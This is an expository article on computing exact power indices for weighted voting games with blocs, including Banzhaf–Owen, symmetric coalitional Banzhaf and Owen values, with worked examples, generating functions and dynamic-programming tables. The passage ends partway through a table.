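# Computing exact power indices for weighted voting with blocs: generating functions and dynamic programming

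## Weighted voting with blocs, and what has to be computed

In weighted voting, some voters have more votes than others. For example, shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and a disciplined party in parliament acts like a single voter with as many votes as it has seats. A proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a certain number, called the quota.

A voter with three times the votes of another often has nowhere near three times the influence. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can do it alone, so all three have the same influence. A voter can also have votes but no influence at all. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*,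 describe three voters with 4, 2 and 1 votes and a quota of 4. The voter with 4 votes decides every question alone, and the other two never affect the outcome even though they hold three of the seven votes.

A power index expresses this influence as a number. It depends only on the voting rule, not on who is persuasive or who agrees with whom on a particular issue. But voters often form groups before a vote. Parties form alliances, for instance, and *Dynamic Programming for Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games with Precoalitions* (Staudacher, Wagner and Filipp, 2021) cites the International Monetary Fund, which requires its member states to form a limited number of groups before its Executive Board votes. An index for such a committee has to account for both which other groups join a coalition and which members of the voter's own group do. Three indices of this kind are in common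 use. Their definitions are short, but computing them exactly for a committee of realistic size is harder.

### Votes, quotas and swings

Game theorists write a weighted voting game as [q; w1, ..., wn], where q is the quota and w1 to wn are the weights of the n voters. W is the sum of the weights. A coalition is any set of voters, including the empty set, and can be thought of as those who vote yes. A coalition S wins, written v(S) = 1, if its total weight is at least q. Otherwise it loses, written v(S) = 0. Normally q is more than half of W, so that two coalitions with no voters in common cannot both win.

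The notation also covers some rules that are not stated in terms of weights. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine yes votes out of fifteen, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. If one ignores abstentions, as Napel does here, this is equivalent to giving each permanent member 7 votes and each of the other ten members 1 vote, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members together have 35 votes, so they need four more supporters. If any permanent member votes no, the other members have at most 38 votes.

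A small committee will serve as the example throughout:

[9; 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 3]

It has six voters, W is 13, and a proposal needs 9 votes to pass. To prepare for the blocs, we name the voters A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and C1, in the order of the list. A1, B1 and C1 have weight 3, A2 has weight 2, and A3 and B2 have weight 1.

Nearly all the calculations are based on swings. A swing for a voter is a losing coalition that becomes winning when that voter joins. With whole-number weights, a coalition without voter i is a swing for i exactly when its weight is from q − w_i to q − 1. For A1, this means a coalition of other voters weighing 6, 7 or 8. For B2, which has a single vote, the coalition must weigh exactly 8.

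### The two indices without blocs

The Banzhaf index is a voter's number of swings divided by the number of coalitions that the other voters can form. There are n − 1 other voters, each either in or out, so there are 2^(n−1) such coalitions:

Banzhaf index of i = Σ 1/2^(n−1) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out voter i, and the bracket equals 1 if S is a swing for i and 0 otherwise. The measure is the probability that voter i decides the outcome when each other voter tosses a fair coin to choose yes or no. According to Napel, Lionel Penrose first proposed it in 1946, and it became popular only after John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

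The Shapley–Shubik index counts the same swings but does not count them equally. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced it in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Here the voters join one after another in random order, and the index is the probability that voter i is the one who completes a winning coalition. Suppose S is a swing for i and has s members. Voter i completes it if the s members of S come first, in any order, then i, and then the remaining n − s − 1 voters, in any order. That happens in s!(n−s−1)! of the n! possible orders, so

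Shapley–Shubik index of i = Σ s!(n−s−1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with 0! equal to 1. The factor is largest for very small and very large coalitions. With six voters it is 1/6 when S is empty or contains all five others, 1/30 when S has one or four members, and only 1/60 when it has two or three.

For the example committee, with all six voters acting independently, the results are as follows.

| Weight of the voter | Swings (out of 32 coalitions) | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
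|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 11/32 | 7/30 |
| 2 | 9 | 9/32 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/32 | 1/20 |

A voter of weight 2 has nearly as much power as one of weight 3, and far more than twice the power of one of weight 1. The Shapley–Shubik indices of the six voters add up to 1, as they always do, because exactly one voter completes the winning coalition in each order. The Banzhaf indices add up to 48/32, or 1.5. Dividing them by their sum gives shares, but Napel warns that these can no longer be meaningfully interpreted as probabilities.

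### Blocs and the vote between them

A bloc, also called an a priori union or a precoalition, is a group of voters who have agreed in advance to act together. The coalition structure is the division of all the voters into non-overlapping blocs, where a voter without partners counts as a bloc of one. Below, m is the number of blocs, p_k is the number of voters in bloc k, and W_k is the bloc's total weight.

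In the example, A1, A2 and A3 form bloc A, with weights 3, 2 and 1. B1 and B2 form bloc B, with weights 3 and 1. C1, with weight 3, is the only member of bloc C. So there are m = 3 blocs, with 3, 2 and 1 members and total weights of 6, 4 and 3.

If every bloc voted as a whole, the vote would reduce to the three-player game [9; 6, 4, 3]. This is the quotient game, in which the blocs replace the voters, each bloc's weight is the sum of its members' weights, and the quota stays the same. A and B together have 10 votes and win, and A and C win with exactly 9. B and C have 7 and lose, so A has a veto.

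The quotient game alone does not determine how much power each member of a bloc has. Owen (1977), in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, modified the Shapley value to measure this. The Shapley value is the general solution for cooperative games, and the Shapley–Shubik index is its special case for voting. Staudacher and colleagues explain that Owen's model assumes the members of a bloc have agreed to stay together and mostly will, but cannot be forced to. The model therefore derives a bloc's power from the vote between blocs, and each member's share of that power from how the member could change the bloc's contribution by staying or leaving.

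The coalitions considered therefore depend on which bloc the voter belongs to. For voter A1 in bloc A, blocs B and C each join or stay out as a whole, while A2 and A3 can join individually. For a voter in bloc B, blocs A and C each join or stay out as a whole. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues point out that part of one bloc never allies with part of another in this model, since only one bloc can split at a time.

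### One formula for three indices

Take a voter i in bloc k. Let R be any set of the other blocs, with r blocs in it, and let T be any set of i's fellow members, with t voters in it. The coalition R ∪ T consists of everyone in the blocs of R together with the voters in T. All three bloc indices then have the form

index of i = Σ_R Σ_T (outer weight of R) · (inner weight of T) · [v(R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ T)]

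The bracket is again 1 for a swing and 0 otherwise. Staudacher and colleagues write the three indices in this common form, and Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2015), in *The Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values revisited*, give the same expressions for the two that bear Owen's name. The indices differ only in their weights:

| Index | Outer weight (between blocs) | Inner weight (within bloc k) |
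|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf–Owen | 1/2^(m−1) | 1/2^(p_k−1) |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | 1/2^(m−1) | t!(p_k−t−1)!/p_k! |
| Owen | r!(m−r−1)!/m! | t!(p_k−t−1)!/p_k! |

The outer column applies the weights of the two plain indices to blocs instead of voters, and the inner column applies them to the p_k members of one bloc. The weights also keep their interpretation. Under the Banzhaf–Owen index, every other bloc tosses one coin for all its members, and every other member of i's bloc tosses a coin individually. Under the Owen index, the blocs arrive in random order, and the members of each bloc arrive consecutively, also in random order. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index uses coin tosses for the other blocs and a random order within i's own bloc.

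The Owen index dates from 1977. Owen published the Banzhaf–Owen index in 1981, replacing the Shapley–Shubik weights with Banzhaf weights at both levels. Alonso-Meijide and Fiestras-Janeiro introduced the mixed index in 2002. The choice between them depends on what the number should measure, but all three use the same swings, so most of the computation is the same.

If every voter is a bloc of one, the inner weight is always 1. The Owen index then reduces to the Shapley–Shubik index, and the Banzhaf–Owen and symmetric coalitional Banzhaf indices reduce to the Banzhaf index. If all voters belong to a single bloc, the outer weight is 1. The Banzhaf–Owen index then reduces to the Banzhaf index, and the other two reduce to the Shapley–Shubik index.

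### Five swings, by listing

For A1 there are four possible sets R (no other bloc, B, C, or both) and four possible sets T (nobody, A2, A3, or both), which makes 16 cases. The table shows the weight of each coalition before A1 joins. Since A1 has 3 votes and the quota is 9, the swings are the cases where that weight is 6, 7 or 8.

| Other blocs in the coalition | No fellow member (0) | A3 (1) | A2 (2) | A2 and A3 (3) |
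|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C (3) | 3 | 4 | 5 | **6, swing** |
| B (4) | 4 | 5 | **6, swing** | **7, swing** |
| B and C (7) | **7, swing** | **8, swing** | 9 | 10 |

A1 has 5 swings. The Banzhaf–Owen index gives each of the 16 cases the same weight, 1/4 · 1/4, so its value for A1 is 5/16.

The other two indices require counting the fellow members in each swing. In a bloc of three, the inner weight is 1/3 when T contains neither or both fellow members, and 1/6 when it contains one. Three of the five swings have weight 1/3 and two have weight 1/6, for a total of 4/3. Multiplying by the outer weight of 1/4 gives a symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index of 1/3. The Owen index also needs the number of blocs in R. Its outer weight is 1/6 for the three swings with only B or only C, and 1/3 for the two swings with both. The Owen index is therefore 1/6 · (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3) +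 1/3 · (1/3 + 1/6) = 11/36.

Each row of the table describes a weighted vote inside bloc A. If B has joined, the members of A together need 5 more votes, so they play the game [5; 3, 2, 1]. If C has joined, they play [6; 3, 2, 1], and if both have, [2; 3, 2, 1]. If neither has, they need 9 votes and have only 6, so no member of A can change the outcome. Staudacher and colleagues credit the game theorist Marcin Malawski with this way of splitting the inner level into several simple votes, and they build their algorithms on it.

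### What the blocs change

The blocs lower A1's Banzhaf index only slightly, from 11/32 to 10/32, but they lower B2's from 3/32 to zero.

This is because, in the quotient game, bloc B can change the outcome only if A has joined and C has not. The coalition then has 6 votes and needs 3 more from B, so the vote inside the bloc is [3; 3, 1]. B1 can supply all 3 votes alone, and B2's single vote is neither enough nor necessary. B2 is in the same position as the weaker voters in the committee with weights 4, 2 and 1.

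B2 loses all three of the swings it had without blocs. Each was with a coalition of A2 and two of the voters with weight 3, which has 8 votes and leaves out A3. With blocs, A2 cannot join B2 without A3, so none of these coalitions can form. A3 has the same weight as B2 and had the same index without blocs, but it keeps one swing, with the coalition of C, A1 and A2, which has 8 votes. This gives A3 a Banzhaf–Owen index of 1/16, so two voters with equal weight can have quite different power depending on their blocs.

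More generally, blocs in this model never create new swings. The formula uses the same coalitions R ∪ T as the plain indices, except those that would split another bloc. A voter's index can still go up because there are fewer cases to divide by, but a voter with no swings stays at zero whatever blocs form.

An often cited example is Luxembourg, which had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, under the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1] for decisions on a proposal from the European Commission. All the other weights are even, so the other members could never reach exactly 11, and Luxembourg had no swing. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, finds that it did have power if it formed a bloc with Belgium and the Netherlands, with a Banzhaf index of 0.1875 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.1. Staudacher and colleagues cite this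 result to illustrate the importance of blocs, but all three of their indices would still give Luxembourg zero, since its partners' votes are even as well. Mayer uses a different model, in which the three countries first take a majority vote among themselves and then cast all five of their votes according to the result. Luxembourg can therefore move five votes by changing sides within the bloc, whereas in Owen's model a member who leaves takes away only its own votes.

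### Why listing does not go far

For small committees, checking every coalition works well. A program can represent each coalition as a binary number, with a 1 for each voter who is in and a 0 for each voter who is out, and count upwards to go through them all. Napel notes that several free online tools do this for plain weighted votes with a moderate number of voters.

The trouble is the number of cases. For one voter in bloc k there are 2^(m−1) sets of other blocs, and for each of them 2^(p_k−1) sets of fellow members, so the listing has

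2^(m−1) · 2^(p_k−1)

cases. In the example this is 16 for a voter in A, 8 for a voter in B and 4 for C1. That is less than the 32 cases per voter without blocs, and in general the grouping saves a lot of work. But every additional bloc doubles the number for all the voters already there, and every additional member of a bloc doubles it for the others in that bloc.

Without blocs, checking every coalition quickly becomes impractical. Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, treat the United States Electoral College as a game of 51 voters, with the electoral votes of the 1990s. For each voter, there are 2^50 coalitions of the others, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checks a billion coalitions per second would need about 13 days for a single voter. Listing only the minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any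 member left, helps little because there are more than 51 trillion of them.

With blocs, the computing time depends heavily on how evenly the voters are spread. If 200 voters are in 20 blocs of 10, each voter has 2^19 · 2^9 cases, about 268 million, and the same computer checks them in under a third of a second. If one of the 20 blocs instead has 60 members, each of those 60 voters has 2^19 · 2^59 cases, and checking them for just one voter would take more than nine million years. The size of the largest bloc, p, therefore matters as much as the number of blocs.

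Nearly all of this work is repetitive, because whether a coalition is a swing depends only on its total weight, and there are far fewer totals than coalitions. If none of the 200 voters has a weight above 5, no coalition can weigh more than 1,000, so the 268 million cases share at most 1,001 different totals. We therefore only need to count the pairs of R and T for each total, which we can do with polynomials or tables, without forming the coalitions one by one. The Banzhaf–Owen index requires only these counts. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index requires them broken down by the size t of T, and the Owen index by both r and t.

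## Choosing an index and preparing the input

For the example committee, the three indices give the following values.

| | Banzhaf–Owen | Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (3 votes) | 5/16 | 1/3 | 11/36 |
| A2 (2 votes) | 5/16 | 1/3 | 11/36 |
| A3 (1 vote) | 1/16 | 1/12 | 1/18 |
| *Bloc A together* | *11/16* | *3/4* | *2/3* |
| B1 (3 votes) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B2 (1 vote) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
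| C1 (3 votes) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| *All six voters* | *19/16* | *5/4* | *1* |

The six voters rank in the same order under each index, and for some purposes only the order matters. But the totals differ, and they are the best guide to which index fits which question.

### Dividing the power of a bloc

The Owen indices of all voters add up to 1 because exactly one voter completes the winning coalition in each order of arrival. That voter belongs to the bloc that completes the coalition in the quotient game. The indices of A's members therefore add up to 2/3, which is A's Shapley–Shubik index in the quotient game [9; 6, 4, 3].

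Under the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, the members of A have a total of 3/4. This equals A's Banzhaf index in the quotient game, because A can change the outcome in three of the four combinations of B and C. In each of these three, exactly one member of A completes the coalition in any given order of arrival, so the inner weights of the members' swings add up to 1 and only the outer weights remain.

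Álvarez Mozos (2011), in *Essays on Cooperative Games with Restricted Cooperation and Simple Games*, says that an index has the quotient game property if the indices of a bloc's members add up to the bloc's index in the quotient game. The Banzhaf–Owen index lacks this property, and Álvarez Mozos reports that Alonso-Meijide and Fiestras-Janeiro devised the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index to remedy this.

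The property matters when the members have something to divide. Carreras and Puente (2021), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of the Coalitional Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, point out that parties in an alliance, especially one that supports a government, have to distribute ministries, parliamentary posts and control of the budget. Their shares should add up to exactly what the alliance has. This is a good argument for Shapley–Shubik weights inside the bloc, but both indices use them there, so it does not determine which weights to use between blocs.

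If the blocs compete for a fixed prize that someone always wins, the Owen index is the natural choice. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index measures how often a bloc can change the outcome. In the example its values add up to 5/4, so they cannot be shares of one prize. Alonso-Meijide, Bowles and colleagues (2008), in *Monotonicity of power in games with a priori unions*, raise the same concern that Banzhaf weights do not guarantee values that add up to at most the amount available.

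Álvarez Mozos argues that a fixed total of 1 has its own drawback, because such an index cannot reflect changes in how easily the committee as a whole can act. Suppose three voters with one vote each switch from majority rule to unanimity, which makes the committee less able to act. Their Shapley–Shubik indices stay at 1/3, but their Banzhaf indices drop from 1/2 to 1/4, because a voter can now change the outcome only if both others are in favour.

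The difference is large for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires 85% of the votes for some important decisions. Brandner, Grech and Paterson (2009), in *Unifying EU Representation at the IMF Executive Board*, a preliminary paper, found that the two plain indices diverge increasingly above a threshold of 67%. At 85%, the Banzhaf index has fallen steeply, while the Shapley–Shubik index has hardly moved. They prefer the Shapley–Shubik index, partly because they find its results more plausible. Leech and Leech (2006), in *Voting power and voting blocs*, argue against using it, particularly for voting blocs. The steep fall is reasonable if the index is meant to measure how often a member can change a decision, because coalitions rarely come close to 85% when the votes are coin tosses.

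### Banzhaf–Owen as a probability

The Banzhaf–Owen index measures how likely a voter is to be crucial to a decision and does not divide a total among voters. *On The Meaning Of Owen–Banzhaf Coalitional Value In Voting Situations* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2004) calculates this likelihood from the voting rule and a probability for every possible pattern of yes and no votes, and shows that the index fits this model under three different interpretations.

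They also found a simple way to express the index, which Alonso-Meijide and colleagues report. For the members of one bloc, it is the plain Banzhaf index of a game between those members and the other blocs. For the members of A, this is the game

[9; 4, 3, 3, 2, 1]

whose players are bloc B, bloc C, A1, A2 and A3. A1 has 5 swings among 16 coalitions, hence 5/16. The members of B play a different game, [9; 6, 3, 3, 1], against bloc A and bloc C.

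This also explains why the totals have no useful meaning. The indices of A1 and A2 are the probabilities of two events that can happen at the same time, so their sum is not the probability of any particular event. The sum can be larger or smaller than the bloc's own Banzhaf index. Staudacher and colleagues give the example [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 3], in which the three voters with one vote form a bloc. Each has a Banzhaf–Owen index of 1/4, for a total of 3/4, but the bloc's index in the quotient game is 1/2.

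In the Catalan parliament of 1995–1999, by contrast, the members' indices add up to less than their bloc's. The five parties had 60, 34, 17, 13 and 11 of the 135 seats, and a majority was 68. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues treat the parties with 34, 13 and 11 seats as a bloc. Each of the three has a Banzhaf–Owen index of 1/8, for a total of 3/8, while the bloc again has 1/2. The discrepancy cannot arise in blocs of one or two members, because the Banzhaf–Owen and symmetric coalitional Banzhaf indices then have the same inner weights.

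In the Catalan example, the parties with 34 and 17 seats have equal power without blocs. With the bloc, all three indices give the party with 17 seats more power than the party with 34: 1/2 against 1/8 under Banzhaf–Owen, 1/2 against 1/6 under the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, and 1/3 against 1/9 under the Owen index. Such a result does not indicate a programming error, because the smaller party can bring its seats to a majority on its own, whereas the larger one depends on what its two partners do.

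The indices react differently when a bloc changes. If A3 leaves bloc A and votes alone, A1's Banzhaf–Owen index stays at 5/16, because A3 was already counted as a separate voter when computing A1's index. If A1 and A2 merge into a single voter with 5 votes, the new voter's index is 5/8, the sum of A1's and A2's previous indices.

Under the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, A3's departure lowers A1's index from 1/3 to 5/16. If A1 leaves instead, A3's index falls from 1/12 to 1/16. Either departure lowers the remaining member's index by the same amount, 1/48. Álvarez Mozos calls this property balanced contributions, and the Owen index has it too. It suits an index meant to describe bargaining between partners. The Banzhaf–Owen index is easier to defend as a measure of whether a voter can tip a vote, because a partner's departure doesn't change which votes the voter can tip.

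The difference between dividing power and measuring decisiveness also appears in the two extreme coalition structures, with every voter alone or all six in one bloc. Banzhaf–Owen equals the Banzhaf index in both cases, and Owen equals the Shapley–Shubik index in both. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index equals the Banzhaf index when every voter is alone and the Shapley–Shubik index when all six form one bloc, so a voter with 3 votes goes from 11/32 to 7/30. Voters who are alone have no common power to divide, but a single bloc of all six is certain to control the outcome, so the index divides a power of 1 among its members.

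### Blocs that hold a vote of their own

None of the three indices has a rule for how members decide inside a bloc. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues are therefore speaking loosely when they describe the indices as a decision on two levels, in which the members of each bloc decide first and their representatives vote afterwards.

If a bloc does have such a rule, another measure of a member's power is the member's Banzhaf index in the internal vote multiplied by the bloc's Banzhaf index in the quotient game. Suppose bloc A decides by a majority of 4 of its 6 votes and then casts all 6 the same way. The internal vote is [4; 3, 2, 1], in which A1 has an index of 3/4 and the other two members have 1/4 each. Bloc A has an index of 3/4 in the quotient game.

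| | Internal vote | Product with 3/4 | Banzhaf–Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 5/16 |
| A2 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 5/16 |
| A3 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 |

With an internal majority of 4, A2 has the same power as A3. A1 needs only one partner, either A2 or A3, so A2's second vote is useless. Under Banzhaf–Owen, A2 has the same power as A1. The number of votes needed from bloc A is 5, 6 or 2, depending on which other blocs have joined, so A2's two votes are often as good as A1's three, and A3's single vote matters only when all 6 are needed.

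Multiplying a member's Banzhaf index in its bloc's internal vote by the bloc's index in the main vote gives the probability that the member decides the final outcome through the internal vote. Mayer's Banzhaf index of 0.1875 for Luxembourg is such a product, 1/2 for the vote among the three Benelux countries times 3/8 for their bloc. The Banzhaf–Owen index gives the probability that a member decides the final outcome with its own votes when its partners are free to vote either way.

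Leech and Leech applied the product to the IMF in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*. In 2003 the IMF's Executive Board had 24 directors, and groups of countries called constituencies elected 16 of them. An elected director casts the votes of the whole constituency and cannot split them. Sweden belonged to the Nordic-Baltic constituency, where it could decide a majority vote in 92 of 128 cases, giving it an index of 0.71875. The constituency's index on the board was 0.09988, so the product for Sweden was 0.0718. In the Board of Governors, where every country votes for itself, Sweden's index was only 0.0397.

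Leech and Leech found that 41 other countries lost all their power, usually because another member of their constituency had a majority of its votes. Estonia had no power even though no member of its constituency had a majority, because its 902 votes could never change the outcome of an internal vote. In the World Bank, where the votes were distributed slightly differently, Estonia could change the outcome in 2 of 128 cases.

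The product is the better model for a body whose representatives must each cast all their votes together. The Banzhaf–Owen index would count cases in which Estonia's 902 votes decide whether a proposal passes the board while its partners vote differently. These cases cannot occur when a director cannot split the vote.

The product requires a voting rule within each bloc, but the IMF constituencies had no formal one. Leech and Leech assumed a simple majority and stress that the scenario is stylized. The Banzhaf–Owen index needs only the weights, the blocs and the quota. It is the better choice for parties or alliances whose members usually vote together but can defect, taking only their own votes with them.

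The product is an exact probability only if every other bloc is as likely to vote yes as no. In the example, this holds for the members of A, because B1 alone controls bloc B and C1 is the only member of bloc C. It fails for B1, because bloc A reaches its majority of 4 in only 3 of 8 cases, with a split of 3 against 3 counting as a no. B1 decides the outcome when A votes yes and C votes no, which has a probability of 3/8 · 1/2 = 3/16, whereas the product gives 1/4.

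### Whole-number weights without rounding

The counting methods require integer weights and an integer quota, whichever index one chooses. Rounding the weights or quota to integers can change which coalitions win.

Rounding the weights can change which coalitions win, and an exact algorithm will then compute the indices of the wrong game. For example, suppose three shareholders have 2.4, 1.4 and 1.2 million shares, and a motion needs more than half of the 5 million. Any two of them can pass it, since even the two smaller ones have 2.6 million together, so each has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. Rounded to the nearest million, the weights are 2, 1 and 1, and a motion needs at least 3 of the 4 votes. The two smaller shareholders can no longer pass it together, so the largest has a veto, and the Banzhaf indices become 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

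Multiplying every weight and the quota by the same positive number does not change which coalitions reach the quota, whereas rounding can. Multiplying by a power of ten turns decimals into integers, so the shareholders' weights become 24, 14 and 12. Multiplying by a common denominator does the same for fractions.

Published percentages are often rounded, so it is better to start from the actual numbers of votes or shares. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues show that a small change in the weights can change the result. Under simple majority, the first voter has all the power when the weights are 51%, 44% and 5%, but all three voters have equal power when the weights are 49%, 44% and 7%.

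Some weights, such as square roots of population figures, cannot become whole numbers by multiplication. A whole-number version of the game still exists, as Staudacher and colleagues note for weighted voting games in general. Because there are finitely many coalitions, there is a gap between the heaviest losing coalition, with weight L, and the lightest winning one, and small changes to the weights do not close it.

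Rounding is safe if we first multiply all the weights by a number c large enough that c times the gap exceeds n, the number of voters. Rounding each scaled weight to the nearest whole number then changes it by at most 1/2. A coalition's total therefore changes by at most n/2, and every winning coalition still weighs more than every losing one. The new quota is the smallest whole number above c·L + n/2.

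For the shareholders, L is 2.4 and the gap is 0.2, so any c above 15 passes the test. With c = 16, the rounded weights are 38, 22 and 19 and the quota is 40, and again any two shareholders win. Passing the test guarantees that the game is unchanged, but the test is stricter than necessary, since smaller numbers also work here.

### Common factors, the quota and the list of blocs

The next step is to divide the weights by their greatest common factor, because smaller weights mean shorter tables. The shareholders' weights of 24, 14 and 12 become 12, 7 and 6. If the quota is a fixed number of votes, it must be divided by the same factor and rounded up. With weights of 6, 4, 4 and 2 and a quota of 9, every coalition has an even weight, so a winning coalition needs at least 10 votes. Dividing by 2 gives weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 5.

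If the rule states the quota as a share of the votes, one calculates it from the final weights. "More than half" means W/2 rounded down, plus 1. The shareholders now have W = 25, so the quota is 13 and the game is [13; 12, 7, 6]. Similarly, "more than two thirds" means 2W/3 rounded down, plus 1. "At least 85%" means 0.85 · W rounded up.

The calculation should use whole numbers throughout. In the standard floating-point arithmetic of most programming languages, 0.55 times 100 comes out slightly above 55, so rounding up gives 56. Calculating 55 · W first, then dividing by 100 and rounding up in whole-number arithmetic, avoids this error.

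Voters with weight 0 can never change the outcome, so Staudacher and colleagues give them an index of 0 and leave them out of the computation. This does not affect the other voters' indices, provided that p_k, the size of the bloc, is reduced by 1 for each voter removed and m is reduced by 1 for each bloc left empty. When voters join in a random order, skipping one without votes does not change who completes the coalition. When coin tosses decide who joins, removing such a voter halves both the number of swings and the number of cases, so their ratio stays the same.

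A3 and B2 each have one vote, but only B2 is powerless, so a small weight is not a reason to remove a voter. For the same reason, a weight that was rounded to 0 has to be restored before this step.

Finally, each voter must belong to exactly one bloc, and a voter without partners needs an entry as a bloc of one. Checking this requires comparing names, since the totals can be right when an entry is wrong. If someone enters A1 in bloc B in place of B1, for example, A1 appears twice and B1 is missing, but there are still six entries and the blocs still weigh 6, 4 and 3, because A1 and B1 both have 3 votes. If a voter really does belong to two groups, deleting one of the entries would change the committee, so the case needs a model that allows overlapping blocs.

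## Counting coalitions by weight with polynomials and tables

A polynomial can count the coalitions of each weight without listing them. The method is easiest to follow when every player joins or stays out independently, as voters do when there are no blocs and as blocs do in the quotient game.

### Turning a committee into a polynomial

For each player of weight w, we write the factor 1 + x^w. The 1 stands for staying out of the coalition and x^w for joining it. The quotient game [9; 6, 4, 3] gives

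(1 + x^6)(1 + x^4)(1 + x^3) = 1 + x^3 + x^4 + x^6 + x^7 + x^9 + x^10 + x^13

Multiplying out the brackets means choosing one term from each bracket, in every possible way, and multiplying the chosen terms. Each choice corresponds to one coalition. For instance, choosing x^6, 1 and x^3 means that A joins, B stays out and C joins. Multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, so the product is x^9, and 9 is the combined weight of A and C.

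No two coalitions in this game have the same weight, so each power of x appears only once. Where several coalitions have the same weight, their terms merge, and the coefficient is the number of coalitions. The six voters of the example committee, [9; 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 3], give

(1 + x)^2 (1 + x^2)(1 + x^3)^3 = 1 + 2x + 2x^2 + 5x^3 + 7x^4 + 6x^5 + 9x^6 + 9x^7 + 6x^8 + 7x^9 + 5x^10 + 2x^11 + 2x^12 + x^13

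The term 5x^3 stands for the five coalitions of weight 3: A1, B1 and C1 on their own, A2 with A3, and A2 with B2. The coefficients add up to 64, the number of coalitions that six voters can form. Mathematicians call such a polynomial a generating function. Leech (2002), in *Computation of power indices*, points out that x only keeps the coefficients for different weights apart and does not measure anything.

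To find the swings of a voter, we need the coalitions of the others, so we leave out the voter's own factor. For A1 this gives

(1 + x)^2 (1 + x^2)(1 + x^3)^2 = 1 + 2x + 2x^2 + 4x^3 + 5x^4 + 4x^5 + 5x^6 + 4x^7 + 2x^8 + 2x^9 + x^10

A1's swings are the coalitions of weight 6, 7 or 8, and there are 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of them, as before. In general,

swings of i = sum of the coefficients from x^(q−w_i) to x^(q−1) in the polynomial without i

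If w_i is larger than q, the sum starts at x^0.

### Recording the size of a coalition

For the Shapley–Shubik index, we also need the number of members in each swing, so we add a second variable, y, and write the factor for a player of weight w as 1 + y·x^w. Each player who joins a coalition contributes one y. The coefficient of y^s x^k in the product is therefore the number of coalitions with s members and weight k.

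For A1, the part of the polynomial with weights 6 to 8 is

(y^2 + 4y^3)x^6 + (2y^3 + 2y^4)x^7 + (y^3 + y^4)x^8

Among A1's 11 swings, one has two members, seven have three and three have four. The factor is 1/60 for swings with two or three members and 1/30 for those with four, so A1's index is again 8 · 1/60 + 3 · 1/30 = 7/30. If we set y to 1, we lose the sizes and get back the counts 5, 4 and 2.

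The two-variable version came first. According to Leech, David Cantor suggested it to Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley, who could previously only estimate the Shapley–Shubik indices for the United States Electoral College by random sampling. Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, then calculated them exactly for 51 voters and confirmed a systematic bias in favour of the larger states. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, outlined generating-function algorithms in a paper on the paradox that a member's power can grow when new members join. Leech credits them with the first use of the method for the Banzhaf index.

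Leech wrote in 2002 that few applied studies had used the method since. By then it had at least two implementations in the computer algebra system Mathematica. Tannenbaum's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (1997) used one for the Electoral College. *Generating functions for computing power indices efficiently* (Bilbao, Fernández and colleagues, 2000) used another for the Council of Ministers of the European Union and also analysed the running time. *On generating functions to compute some power measures for weighted majority games* (Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and colleagues, 2024) extended generating functions to the Johnston index, which gives a voter less credit for a swing if other members of the resulting coalition are also indispensable.

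### The same multiplication in a table

A program does not have to work with formulas. It can store the coefficients in a table T, where T(x) is the number of coalitions of weight x. Multiplying a polynomial by 1 + x^w means adding to it a copy of itself in which every exponent is w higher. In the table, this becomes

new T(x) = old T(x) + old T(x − w)

The rule can also be explained without polynomials. Among the voters entered so far, a coalition of weight x either leaves out the newest voter or includes it. The old T(x) is the number of coalitions that leave the voter out. If a coalition includes the voter, its other members weigh x − w, and the old T(x − w) is the number of ways to choose them.

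Dynamic programming is the general name for this approach, in which a program builds up a table step by step and reuses the stored entries. It needs only the weights from 0 to q − 1, because no swing weighs more than that and the rule never looks at heavier coalitions. The procedure is:

```
T(0) = 1
T(1), ..., T(q-1) = 0
for each voter, with weight w:
    for x = q-1 down to w:
        T(x) = T(x) + T(x-w)
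```

T(0) starts at 1 because there is one empty coalition. The table for the example committee changes as follows.

| Voter added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
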